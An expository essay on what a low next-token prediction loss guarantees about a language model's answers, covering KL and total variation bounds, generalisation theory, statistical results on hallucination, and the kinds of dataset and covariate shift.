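# Why next-token prediction guarantees correctness only on average, and how the guarantee weakens under covariate shift

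## What next-token training measures

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for each thing that could come next. Next-token prediction is the task of getting those probabilities right. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) traces the idea to Claude Shannon's work of 1948 and 1951. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge of language and the world from training on this task with enormous collections of text. The training counts as successful when the model's average error is low on text like the training text. People then ask the model particular questions, some of them unlike anything in that text. Much of what a low average error guarantees about the answers can be derived exactly.

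### Tokens, contexts and the next-token distribution

Models process text as tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words, drawn from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, and its designers decide how. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model with about 12.5 trillion tokens of training text, describes a tokenizer in which one token can span several words. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers in the report's comparison. An error "per token" therefore means slightly different things for different models, and some researchers measure error per byte instead.

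The context is the text a model has so far. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use the context "So long and thanks for", after which their illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. To generate text, software draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. A model answers a question the same way. If the context asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", a good model puts high probability on "Charles" and, once "Charles" is added, on "Darwin".

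Let x be a context and y a possible next token. The model's probability for y after x is p(y|x). The true probability, p*(y|x), is how often y follows x in the source of the text. The training distribution, D, gives the probability of each context in training.

"True" here means true to the text. If most people who write a certain sentence finish it with a popular mistake, p* puts most of its probability on that mistake, and so does a perfect next-token predictor. In the mathematics, correctness means agreement with p*. The training loss does not measure whether p* agrees with the facts.

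### Teacher forcing and the log loss

During training, the model receives a real passage, and at each position the loss compares its predicted distribution with the token that actually came next. The real token then joins the context, whatever the model would have produced, so every context that enters the loss is real text. This method is called teacher forcing, and Bachmann and Nagarajan credit it to Williams and Zipser (1989). They stress that it differs from generation, where the model's own earlier tokens become part of the context.

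One passage yields many predictions because the model uses each beginning of the passage as context to predict the next token. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, calculates about 300 billion predictions for Pythia, a public suite of research models. Training took 143,000 steps, each using 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens.

The score for a single prediction is the log loss, −ln p(y|x), where x is the context and y is the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats, or in bits if the logarithm is base 2. It is 0 when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, 0.69 nats at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 nats at 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

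*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) uses the context "The food was" with continuations such as "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". The example below assumes that these three are the only possibilities and uses invented probabilities.

| Next token | True probability p* | Model's probability p | Log loss if this token comes next (nats) |
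|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| expensive | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| bland | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.30 |

If the passage continues with "bland", the loss at that position is 2.30 nats. Over many passages with this context, the next token follows the distribution p*, so the average loss is 0.50 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 1.61 + 0.25 × 2.30, or about 1.16 nats.

A model that predicted p* exactly would still have an average loss of 1.04 nats here, the entropy of the next token, because the context does not determine what the food was like. The remaining 0.12 nats is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from p* to p, which is the extra loss from using p when the true distribution is p*.

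The split holds for any context and any model. Start from an identity that needs no assumption beyond p being above zero wherever p* is:

−ln p(y|x) = −ln p*(y|x) + ln [ p*(y|x) / p(y|x) ]

Now average both sides over y, with the frequencies that p* gives. The first term on the right becomes the entropy of the next token after x, and the second becomes the KL divergence. Averaging once more, over contexts x from D, gives:

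average log loss = average entropy of p* + average KL divergence from p* to p

The entropy term does not depend on p, so training cannot change it. The KL term is never negative. (Because the logarithm is concave, the average of ln(p/p*) is at most the logarithm of the average of p/p*. That average is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most zero.) The KL term is zero only where p equals p*. A model therefore minimises the average log loss if and only if it minimises the average KL divergence, which *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) states as a formal proposition. The same split applies outside language, and *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a physics paper, calls the entropy term the irreducible loss.

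### Excess loss, total variation distance and support

The excess loss, ε, is the model's average log loss minus the lowest average that any predictor could reach. By the split above, that lowest average is the entropy, so ε is the D-average of the KL divergence. By the chain rule, which *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses, the KL divergence between the true and the model's distribution over whole documents is the sum, over all positions, of the expected KL divergence for the next token, where every expectation runs over real documents. An excess of 0.01 nats per token therefore adds up to 10 nats over a document of 1,000 tokens.

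Nobody can read ε off a training run, because nobody knows the entropy of human text. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest average loss among the models it studies as a rough estimate of that entropy, about 0.71 bits per byte. Since the best of those models still has some excess loss, this figure is an upper bound on the entropy, apart from sampling noise. A KL divergence of 0.1 bits per byte is about 14 per cent of this estimate. The argument below takes a small ε as given, but training does not always achieve one. Bachmann and Nagarajan built an easy path-finding task on which teacher forcing failed to produce an accurate predictor, even for problems from the training distribution.

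Nats are hard to interpret, so much of the theory uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the individual probabilities. In the table it is 0.2, the gap on "delicious", so any yes-or-no statement about the next token has a probability under p within 0.2 of its true probability. Where only one next token is right, the distance is the chance that a token from the model is wrong. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence (0.24 in the example), so a small KL divergence in a context guarantees a small total variation distance in that context. The measure also applies to whole sequences, and *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026) uses it to compare the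 true distribution over them with the one a model generates.

The support of D is the set of contexts to which D gives a probability above zero. Saunshi and colleagues state the standard result that a model minimises the average log loss exactly when it equals p* at every context in the support. Contexts outside the support have zero weight in the average, so the model's predictions there don't affect its loss.

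It is more useful to let D stand for the wider source of text from which the finite training corpus is sampled, and ε for the excess loss on fresh text from that source, than to define both on the corpus itself. Izzo describes the predictor that would minimise the loss on the corpus if a model could represent any function. The probability it gives to y after x is the number of times y followed x divided by the number of times x occurred. Contexts of 20 tokens or more seldom recur, so for most of them this predictor gives probability 1 to the one continuation in the corpus. It would have memorised its data, and it would have no prediction for a context the corpus lacks. The corpus loss is also an average, though, so the argument would change little if D were the corpus.

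### The argument in four premises

1. Training minimises an average over contexts drawn from D.
2. A small excess loss bounds only a D-average of the distance between p and p*.
3. Such a bound permits large errors on any set of contexts that is rare under D.
4. In use, contexts come from a deployment distribution, Q, which may favour that set.

A low training loss therefore does not by itself guarantee a good answer to a particular question, or even a low average error over the questions people actually ask. Either guarantee requires a further fact about how Q relates to D or how the model's errors are distributed. The premises of this argument are not equally secure, so each is tested below.

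The claim about averages nearly restates the loss and is hard to dispute as a description of pretraining, but one can dispute whether the average is all that matters. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that infinitely many functions can match the training data and still differ on other inputs. Which one a model learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies to learn some functions over others that come from the architecture, the optimiser and other design choices. These biases may well be benign, but they are not part of the loss, so a low loss is not evidence that they are benign.

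A language model's average error can be small even when its error varies widely between contexts, as Izzo found by comparing Pythia models with the counts in their own training corpus. He used a sample of contexts that covers a range of lengths and frequencies. For a fifth of the sample, the total variation distance between model and counts was at most 0.0056, which is practically perfect agreement, but in a long tail of contexts the two differed a great deal. Some of that tail comes from noise in the counts rather than model error, and the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters, far from industrial scale, so the size of the tail is weak evidence about current systems.

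A model with a low average loss can still make large errors on rare contexts. Saunshi and colleagues consider a task whose contexts make up 0.001 of the training distribution. A model could have an excess loss of 1000ε on all of them and zero on everything else, and still average ε. If ε is 0.01 nats, the excess loss on the rare contexts is 10 nats. Where only one next token is right, a loss of 10 nats means that the model gives that token a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Saunshi and colleagues call this the worst case and rightly add that real errors may be spread more evenly. The word "permits" in the third premise therefore means only that a low average loss does not rule out such errors. A model might do very well on rare contexts, but someone who knows only its average loss has no grounds for saying so.

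The last premise is empirical. A covariate shift is a change in how often contexts occur while p* for each context stays the same. The mix of things people type into a chatbot probably differs from the mix of text in a training corpus. The effect on average error depends on which contexts are more common under Q than in training. If the model handles those contexts well, its average error falls.

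The argument applies most directly to the pretrained model, but current systems are trained further. *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace* (Kim, de Wynter and colleagues, 2026) describes several later stages as typical of frontier models, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Supervised fine-tuning on instructions and good responses keeps the log loss but changes D. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, a reward for what the model itself writes, so the four premises do not apply to it unchanged.

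## What a low average loss implies for a single answer

Suppose a model has an excess loss of 0.02 nats per token. If a token averages four bytes, that is about 1 per cent of the entropy of text, roughly estimated at 0.71 bits per byte, so the model would be an excellent predictor. An excess loss this low limits the model's errors fairly strongly over many contexts from D, but it implies almost nothing about the error in any one context. Even if the model's predictions matched the text perfectly, its answer could still be false.

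### From the average to one context

Let k(x) be the KL divergence from p* to p in context x. The excess loss is the average of k(x) over contexts from D, here 0.02. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance in context x is at most √(k(x)/2). The square root is a concave function, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. So

mean total variation distance ≤ mean of √(k(x)/2) ≤ √(0.02/2) = 0.1

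For any yes-or-no statement about the next token, such as "it is a number", the model's probability differs from the true one by at most 0.1 on average over D. This bound is nearly tight. If the next token were a fair coin toss in every context and the model always gave the two sides 0.6 and 0.4, the difference would be 0.1 and the excess loss would be 0.0204 nats.

The guarantee is stronger for questions with only one right token. There, k(x) is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for the right token, so the chance of a wrong token is 1 − e^(−k(x)). This function is also concave, so if k(x) averages 0.02 over a set of such questions, the mean chance of error is at most 1 − e^(−0.02), just under 2 per cent.

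Markov's inequality limits the total probability of contexts where the divergence k(x) is large. Since k(x) is never negative, good contexts cannot offset bad ones in the average. Contexts with a divergence of 1 nat or more contribute at least their total probability to the average, so their total probability is at most 0.02. More generally, contexts with a divergence of a nats or more have a total probability of at most 0.02/a.

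| Divergence in the context, at least (nats) | Largest possible share of D | Model's probability for the right token at that divergence, if only one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1 in 485 million |

Every row in the table is possible. The last row is the worst case that Saunshi and colleagues describe, where all the excess loss falls on 0.1 per cent of D. Even 0.1 per cent of the 300 billion predictions in Pythia's training would be 300 million predictions.

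For someone whose question is a random draw from D and who knows nothing else about it, the chance that the divergence is below 1 nat is at least 98 per cent, which is good enough. But people usually know what their question is. For a fixed context x with probability D(x), the average guarantees only that k(x) ≤ 0.02/D(x). A context of a few dozen tokens can easily have a probability of one in a trillion, which makes the limit 20 billion nats. Confidence in that one answer therefore requires other evidence, such as checking it. The 98 per cent figure is also no longer guaranteed if the deployment distribution favours contexts where the divergence is large.

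### Why nobody knows ε

Using any of these inequalities requires an upper limit on ε, but loss measurements don't provide a useful one because the entropy of text is unknown. Comparing two models on the same text gives only a lower limit. The entropy cancels, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their excess losses, and the worse model's ε is at least that large.

An upper limit on ε requires a lower limit on the entropy. Estimating the entropy after a context directly would take many continuations of that context, but a long context usually occurs only once. One cannot tell from a single continuation whether the source could have continued in only one way or in a thousand. The only safe assumption is that the entropy is at least zero, which makes ε at most the whole loss. At four bytes per token, a loss of 0.71 bits per byte is about 2 nats per token. Pinsker's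 inequality then limits the mean distance to about 1, which is uninformative because the distance between any two distributions is at most 1.

Training may also be unable to remove part of ε. If the class of models is misspecified, no member of it equals p*, and even the best member has a positive excess loss, however much text there is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with trigram models, which predict each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind", and the same sentence with "He" should end in "his mind". Both contexts end in "out of", so a trigram model has to make the same prediction for each. If the two are equally common, the model is wrong at least half the time, and its excess loss at that position is at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Modern models use far more than two words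 of context, and nobody knows how much of their excess loss training can't remove.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

Even a model with an ε of exactly zero is guaranteed to match p* only on the support of D. Several models can have the same minimal loss but behave differently outside that support, so even unlimited data from D cannot single out one of them. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) call this non-identifiability in *Position*.

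Their simplest example is an artificial language whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Every string therefore follows two rules. The numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero under the training distribution, and p* is undefined for what comes next. A model still produces a continuation. It might add "bb", which would make the numbers match, but the loss is the same whether or not it does.

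Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on this language and then gave it eight-letter prompts that broke the rule about order. The completed strings had equal numbers of a's and b's in 43.7 per cent of cases, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with zero before training. They also trained two models with an extra loss term, which encouraged equal numbers in one model and discouraged them in the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but kept the numbers equal at very different rates.

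A low loss clearly does not determine what a model does outside the support of its training distribution. In the experiment, though, ordinary training did not produce arbitrary behaviour there. The transformer followed half of the grammar fairly often, although nothing in the loss required it to, and Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to its inductive biases. Only deliberate extra training raised or lowered that rate by much.

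The example uses a tidy grammar in which some strings have a probability of exactly zero. Real text is so varied that hardly any string does, but Reizinger and colleagues have a second result that covers this case. It concerns in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from worked examples in the prompt. Earlier theory had shown that for a certain kind of artificial source, a mixture of hidden Markov models, a perfect predictor learns in context once the prompt holds enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues prove that for any ε above zero and every sufficiently long prompt, some distribution lies within ε of the source in KL divergence but still gives the wrong answer the highest probability. This is possible because, as in the table above, a long prompt is so improbable that a wrong prediction after it adds almost nothing to the average.

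The proposition is an existence result. It allows a different distribution for each prompt length, so it does not show that any single model fails on all long prompts, and trained models do learn in context. But it does show that a model can be within ε of the source and still be unable to do what a perfect predictor of the source can do.

### What finite-sample theory adds

So far ε has been the excess loss on fresh text, but training lowers the loss on a finite corpus. The generalisation gap is the difference between the loss on fresh text and the loss on that corpus. Classical theory bounds this gap for independent examples, but tokens are not independent, because each token depends on those before it and neighbouring predictions share most of their context.

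Yüksel and Flammarion (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction*, analyze this dependence for text from an order-k Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the k tokens before it. They study the model with the lowest loss on the corpus and assume that its logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, are bounded and do not change too abruptly. The model's prediction error on the corpus sequences falls at the optimal rate as the number of tokens grows. On new sequences, the error has an additional term that depends on how quickly the influence of earlier tokens fades. Yüksel and Flammarion point out that the error need not grow exponentially with k. It does for a model that only counts what followed each sequence of k tokens, because the number of possible sequences is the vocabulary size to the power k.

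*On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds for the transformers that developers train in practice. The bounds use Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random noise. In this analysis, generalisation depends on the number of training sequences, their maximum length and the number of parameters.

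Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, do not assume that the model class contains the true source, which makes their setting closer to real text. One of their bounds is

expected gap ≤ (2B + ln V) × √(τI / 2NT)

Here B is the largest absolute value a logit can have, V is the vocabulary size, and NT is the number of tokens in N sequences of length T. I is the mutual information between the corpus and the trained model, roughly how many nats of information the weights contain about that particular corpus. τ measures how slowly the source's dependence on earlier tokens fades. By definition, τ is at least four times the context length, because two context windows overlap until their starts are a full context length apart.

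The bound is loose for a language model. Plausible values are B = 10, a vocabulary of 50,000, contexts of 2,048 tokens and 300 billion tokens of text. With these values, I must be at most about 31 nats, or 44 bits, to guarantee a gap of no more than 0.02 nats. That is enough to store the day and month of five people's birthdays, and any useful language model retains far more from its corpus. The formula therefore cannot guarantee a small gap for such a model, though the real gap may well be small. It is more informative about scaling, since four times as much text halves the bound if the other quantities stay fixed.

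Kavian and colleagues also trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Longer contexts lowered both training and test loss, but they lowered training loss more, so the gap between the two widened.

Each of these analyses concerns the expected loss on new sequences from the same source, not the loss on a single context. Kavian and colleagues also average over possible training corpora. If the gap is small, a developer can expect the average loss on new text from that source to be close to the average on the training corpus. But that average doesn't show which contexts the loss comes from, or how much of it is entropy.

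*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* gives a stronger result than a bound on one token at a time. With a large enough model, next-token training can yield k-token continuations that no test of limited computing power can distinguish from those in real documents. The required model size grows only polynomially in k and does not depend on the length of the document. This helps to explain why long passages of generated text are coherent. But the test's success rate is still an average over documents from the training distribution. If all of a model's faults lie in contexts with a total probability of 0.001, they can change the rate at which such a test accepts its text by at most 0.001.

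### Matching the text and being correct

So far, "error" has meant a departure from p*. But a person who asks a question wants a true answer, and the text may not contain one.

Suppose that the text answers a class of questions wrongly at some rate. "The answer is wrong" is an event, so its probabilities under the model and under the text differ by at most the total variation distance. It follows at once that

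model's error rate ≤ text's error rate + distance between the two distributions of answers

The same reasoning gives a lower limit, which is the text's error rate minus the distance. If the text is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the distance is 0.1, the model's error rate can be anything from 0 to 20 per cent. As the distance shrinks towards zero, the model's error rate approaches 10 per cent, because a model that predicts the text more closely also reproduces its mistakes more closely.

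This holds when software samples the answer from the model's distribution. If it always picks the most probable answer instead, the result depends on how the mistakes are spread across writers and questions. The most probable answer is always right if one in ten writers gets each question wrong, but if every writer repeats the same myth on a tenth of the questions, it is wrong on all of those questions.

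Large corpora contain many factual errors, which Kalai and colleagues list among the causes of errors in base models (models that have only been pretrained). They add that later training reduces some of the errors that models copy, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Errors from error-free text

If the text contains no falsehoods, only the distance remains in the inequality, but a low loss still does not guarantee a truthful model. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that, for certain kinds of fact, a model that predicts well must produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, at a rate we can estimate from the training data.

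Suppose, for example, that a person's date of birth appears nowhere in the training data, and that a passage reads "She was born on". The true source always continues with the right date. Without that information, the best prediction gives each of 365 days the same probability, for a log loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats. Putting probability on "I have no idea" would raise the loss, since biographical text hardly ever continues that way. So a model that predicts as well as its data allow will generate a wrong date 364 times out of 365. If such contexts make up 0.3 per cent of D, they add less than 0.018 nats to the average, so a model can have an excess loss of 0.02 nats and still be almost certain to err on each of them.

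Kalai and Vempala estimate how common these gaps are with an old method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Someone who samples butterflies and catches many species only once should expect the next catch to be a new species fairly often. The fraction of the sample made up of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next draw is new. For facts, this fraction is called the singleton rate. It is used to estimate how many facts the data lack, and the model may still reproduce every fact seen once correctly.

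The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Documents are independent draws from a source that does not change, and each contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary claim that may be true or false.
- The training documents contain no false factoids, and the model writes without a prompt.
- False factoids far outnumber true ones: the number of true ones is at most e^(−s) times the number of false ones.
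- Given the training data, every unseen factoid is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability of appearing (the regularity assumption).

Then for any learning algorithm and n training documents, with probability at least 1 − η,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/η − √(6 ln(6/η)/n)

The miscalibration is the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the source's, after the source's probabilities are averaged within each group of claims to which the model gives about the same probability. It is zero for a perfect predictor, but also for a model that spreads its probability evenly over every claim, so calibration is a much weaker requirement than accuracy.

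The idea of the proof is that a calibrated model gives unseen claims, taken together, about as much probability as the source does. Under the regularity assumption, nothing distinguishes the true unseen claims from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false. So nearly all of that probability falls on false claims.

### The version with questions and answers

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to prompts and to answers of "I don't know". They did so by comparing generation with an easier task. A judge receives either a valid output from the training distribution or an error chosen uniformly at random, with equal chances, and has to say which it is. Any language model can serve as the judge: call an output valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. If c is the rate at which this judge is mistaken, then without prompts

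model's error rate ≥ 2c − (number of valid outputs / number of errors) − m

where m is the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the set of outputs above the threshold.

The proof starts from 2c, which is the fraction of errors above the threshold plus the training distribution's probability of outputs below it. Each error above the threshold has a model probability greater than 1 divided by the number of errors, so the model generates these errors with a total probability at least equal to their fraction of all errors. The model's total probability for outputs below the threshold is at most m lower than the training distribution's. Valid outputs below the threshold have a total model probability of at most (number of valid outputs / number of errors), and errors make up the rest. Adding the model's error probabilities above and below the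 threshold gives the bound.

Here m measures miscalibration, and training on log loss tends to make it small. If we multiply the model's probabilities above the threshold by a common factor and rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1, the slope of the loss with respect to that factor has magnitude m when the factor is 1. If m is not zero, a small change in the factor lowers the loss, so m is near zero for a model that can express such changes and has reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning.

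For arbitrary facts the result becomes concrete. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of the others, and the training text either gives it or says "I don't know". With N training examples, any algorithm satisfies the following with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − m

If a model is trained on 100 million examples of birthdays, each with 364 wrong answers, and the singleton rate is 20 per cent, its error rate is at least 18 per cent minus m. Kalai and colleagues also give a calibrated algorithm with an error rate of at most about 20.1 per cent under the same conditions, so the bound can't be improved much. The 2023 formula would have been useless here because, at 99 per cent confidence and with 364 false dates for each true one, its third term alone subtracts 0.82, which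 is more than the singleton rate.

This is consistent with the earlier inequality, by which a model of error-free text errs no more often than its distance from that text. If a calibrated model errs on 18 per cent of birthday questions, its distance from the true distribution of answers to them is at least 0.18. The theorem limits how well anyone can learn arbitrary facts from a finite sample, and next-token prediction does not cause that limit. The log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training on whole documents at once would have the same objective. Kalai and colleagues stress that their argument covers any method of fitting a distribution to text.

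Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models simple enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. That is half the slope one might expect, but miscalibration, which is subtracted in the theorem's bound, rose as well. When Miao and Kearns deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples, hallucination fell by up to 40 per cent. Fine-tuned transformers followed the same general pattern. The paper's listed reviewers are A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, evidently the two people who proved the theorem, so the test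 is somewhat less independent than it looks.

### How much rests on the assumptions

The theorem covers fewer kinds of error than people often assume. Kalai and Vempala exclude systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, because a model can learn the rule. They also see no statistical reason for errors about facts that occur many times in the training data. Most publications appear in many places, so they conclude that invented citations, a notorious kind of hallucination, need another explanation, perhaps limited model capacity.

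A system can avoid hallucinating entirely. Kalai and colleagues describe one that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system is badly miscalibrated as a model of text, as their bound implies it must be. They argue that hallucination persists after further training largely because of how developers grade models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers only as right or wrong, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know".

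Whether more data helps depends on the kind of fact. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that, with enough good-quality data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small. It responds to an argument from computability theory that every model must err on some inputs out of infinitely many, and it bears on the singleton bounds only indirectly. For a fixed stock of facts, a growing corpus lowers the singleton rate. But Kalai and Vempala observe that in many natural collections, a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows, as with the unremarkable details in the minutes of public meetings.

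The result depends mostly on the regularity assumption, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They keep that assumption and the assumption that facts are rare, but drop calibration. Suppose that at most 1,000 claims are true and a million are unseen. Since all unseen claims are equally likely to be true, each has a chance of at most 1 in 1,000. A model that gives any probability to an unseen claim therefore hallucinates with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent, whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration helps only if the model never goes beyond its data. In this framework, a claim is "true" if the source could have produced it, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating when it generates a correct statement that Wikipedia would never contain.

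*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) changes the assumption because it would make scientific discovery impossible: no learner could state a true fact it had not seen, except by extraordinary luck. The paper instead posits a "frontier" of unseen claims that the data make plausible but do not settle. If each of these claims has between a 10 and a 30 per cent chance of being true, a model that makes them can expect between 0.11 and 0.43 discoveries per falsehood. In the paper's experiments on materials science and gene regulation, models trained on data with more singletons made more correct new predictions. This objection changes what the bound means more than it weakens it. A model that makes unseen claims still produces falsehoods in a predictable proportion, but some of its claims are now valuable.

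The version with prompts also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the questions in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect higher error rates where it fails. That is a reasonable guess about unusual questions, but they do not prove it, and error rates could also fall. For example, if people mostly ask about Einstein's birthday and seldom about a stranger's, the error rate will be lower than the singleton rate suggests.

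## What covariate shift means for a language model

If users ask about Einstein's birthday more often than the training text does, the frequency of a context has changed but the right answer has not. This is a covariate shift. The probability of an input x together with its output y is the probability of x times the probability of y given x, and a covariate shift changes only the probability of x:

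training: D(x) × p*(y|x)

deployment: Q(x) × p*(y|x)

In statistics, a covariate is an input variable. Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while p* stays the same. The second condition is surprisingly hard to meet for language, although people often call any unfamiliar input a covariate shift.

### The dataset-shift literature

The usual reference for covariate shift is a paper of 2000 by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. He proposed weighting the log-likelihood of each training example by the density ratio, Q(x)/D(x), which is how many times likelier the input is in deployment than in training. If L(x) is the model's expected loss on input x, then

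sum of Q(x) × L(x) = sum of D(x) × [Q(x)/D(x)] × L(x)

provided that D(x) is above zero wherever Q(x) is. The left side is the average loss in deployment. The right side is a weighted average over training inputs, so anyone who knows the density ratio can estimate it from data drawn from D. Both sides can use the same L(x) only because p* is the same in training and deployment.

Dataset shift is the general name for any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and outputs in training and in use. It is also the subject of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a volume that Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and others edited for the MIT Press in 2009. Shimodaira contributed to it, as did Amos Storkey, who set covariate shift beside several other kinds of change. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and others published a "unifying view" of the field, but the terminology still varies. Michel (2021), in *Learning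 Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, uses these definitions:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs, p(x) | The output given the input, p(y\|x) |
| Label shift | How often each output occurs, p(y) | The input given the output, p(x\|y) |
| Concept shift | The output given the input, p(y\|x) | How often each input occurs, p(x) |
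| Sub-population shift | The proportions in which several domains are mixed | The distribution within each domain |

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers on natural language processing. It uses "label shift" for what Michel calls concept shift, and "full shift" for a change in both p(x) and p(y|x).

Michel describes a well-known flaw in some datasets that illustrates covariate shift. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Researchers had paid people to write contradictions, and the writers often just added "not" or "never". Models trained on these pairs learned to associate negation with contradiction, and they failed on pairs where a sentence containing "not" followed from the other. The correct label for each pair had not changed, but such pairs were more common than in the training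 data.

An example of label shift is a filter for abusive comments that moves from a forum where 1 per cent of comments are abusive to one where 20 per cent are. Abusive comments read alike on both forums, and so do harmless ones. If a certain insult occurs in 20 per cent of abusive comments and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones, then by Bayes' theorem a comment with that insult has a 29 per cent probability of being abusive on the old forum and a 91 per cent probability on the new one. The correct output for the same input has changed, so this is not covariate shift.

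Hupkes and colleagues illustrate concept shift with the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review.

### When the output becomes part of the input

For a language model, the input is the context and the output is the next token, which then joins the next context. Unlike in ordinary classification, the frequencies of these inputs cannot change unless p* changes somewhere. This is because the probability of a document is the product of its next-token probabilities, beginning with the first token after an empty context. If p* stayed the same after every context, including the empty one, every document would keep its old probability, and so would every context. Hupkes and colleagues similarly list language modelling among the places where full shift may occur, because changes in p(x) there translate directly into changes in p(y|x).

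The definition works again once we separate the text that somebody supplies from the text that the model has to predict. A user writes the prompt, and nobody asks the model to predict it. Covariate shift then means that prompts change in frequency while p* stays the same for every token of the answer. (The model's own tokens also enter the context as it writes, which is a further source of shift.)

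### Rare topics and unfamiliar prompts

Suppose a certain tropical disease is the subject of one in a million training contexts, but one in ten of the contexts a clinic's chatbot receives. Contexts about the disease are then, as a group, 100,000 times more likely in deployment than in training. If the same answers would be correct in both settings, this is purely a covariate shift. The clinic's users will therefore encounter any errors the model makes about the disease.

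A prompt unlike any document is harder to classify, because it can be missing from the corpus and still belong to the support of D, the wider source of text. A context with a probability of one in a thousand trillion has only about a 1 per cent chance of occurring in 12.5 trillion tokens, the size of the *Motif 3* corpus. But p* is still defined for that context, so a change in its frequency can be a covariate shift. If the context is missing from the corpus, the model has to predict what comes next using what it learned from similar contexts.

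Outside the support of D, D(x) is zero. The conditional p*(y|x) is the probability of x followed by y, divided by the probability of x, so here it is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether p* has stayed the same there. Shimodaira's weights also fail, because there are no training examples to weight.

Sometimes a rule determines the right output anyway. If the training text contained no sums of 40-digit numbers, arithmetic would still determine the answers, and one could reasonably call a prompt that asks for such a sum a covariate shift, with arithmetic instead of p* defining the correct output. But often no such rule exists. In the artificial language that Reizinger and colleagues used, the prompt "abaa" already breaks the grammar, so the grammar does not define a correct continuation. Whether to call such a prompt a covariate shift is then a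 matter of convention.

### Changed facts and changed aims

After an election, the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change even though people ask the question in the same words and just as often. This is concept shift. A model with no excess loss on the old text would still give the old name, and reweighting the training examples would not help, because the old name follows the question in all of them. Michel counts change over time among the main causes of distribution shift. New words and topics also appear over time, so p(x) usually changes as well as p(y|x).

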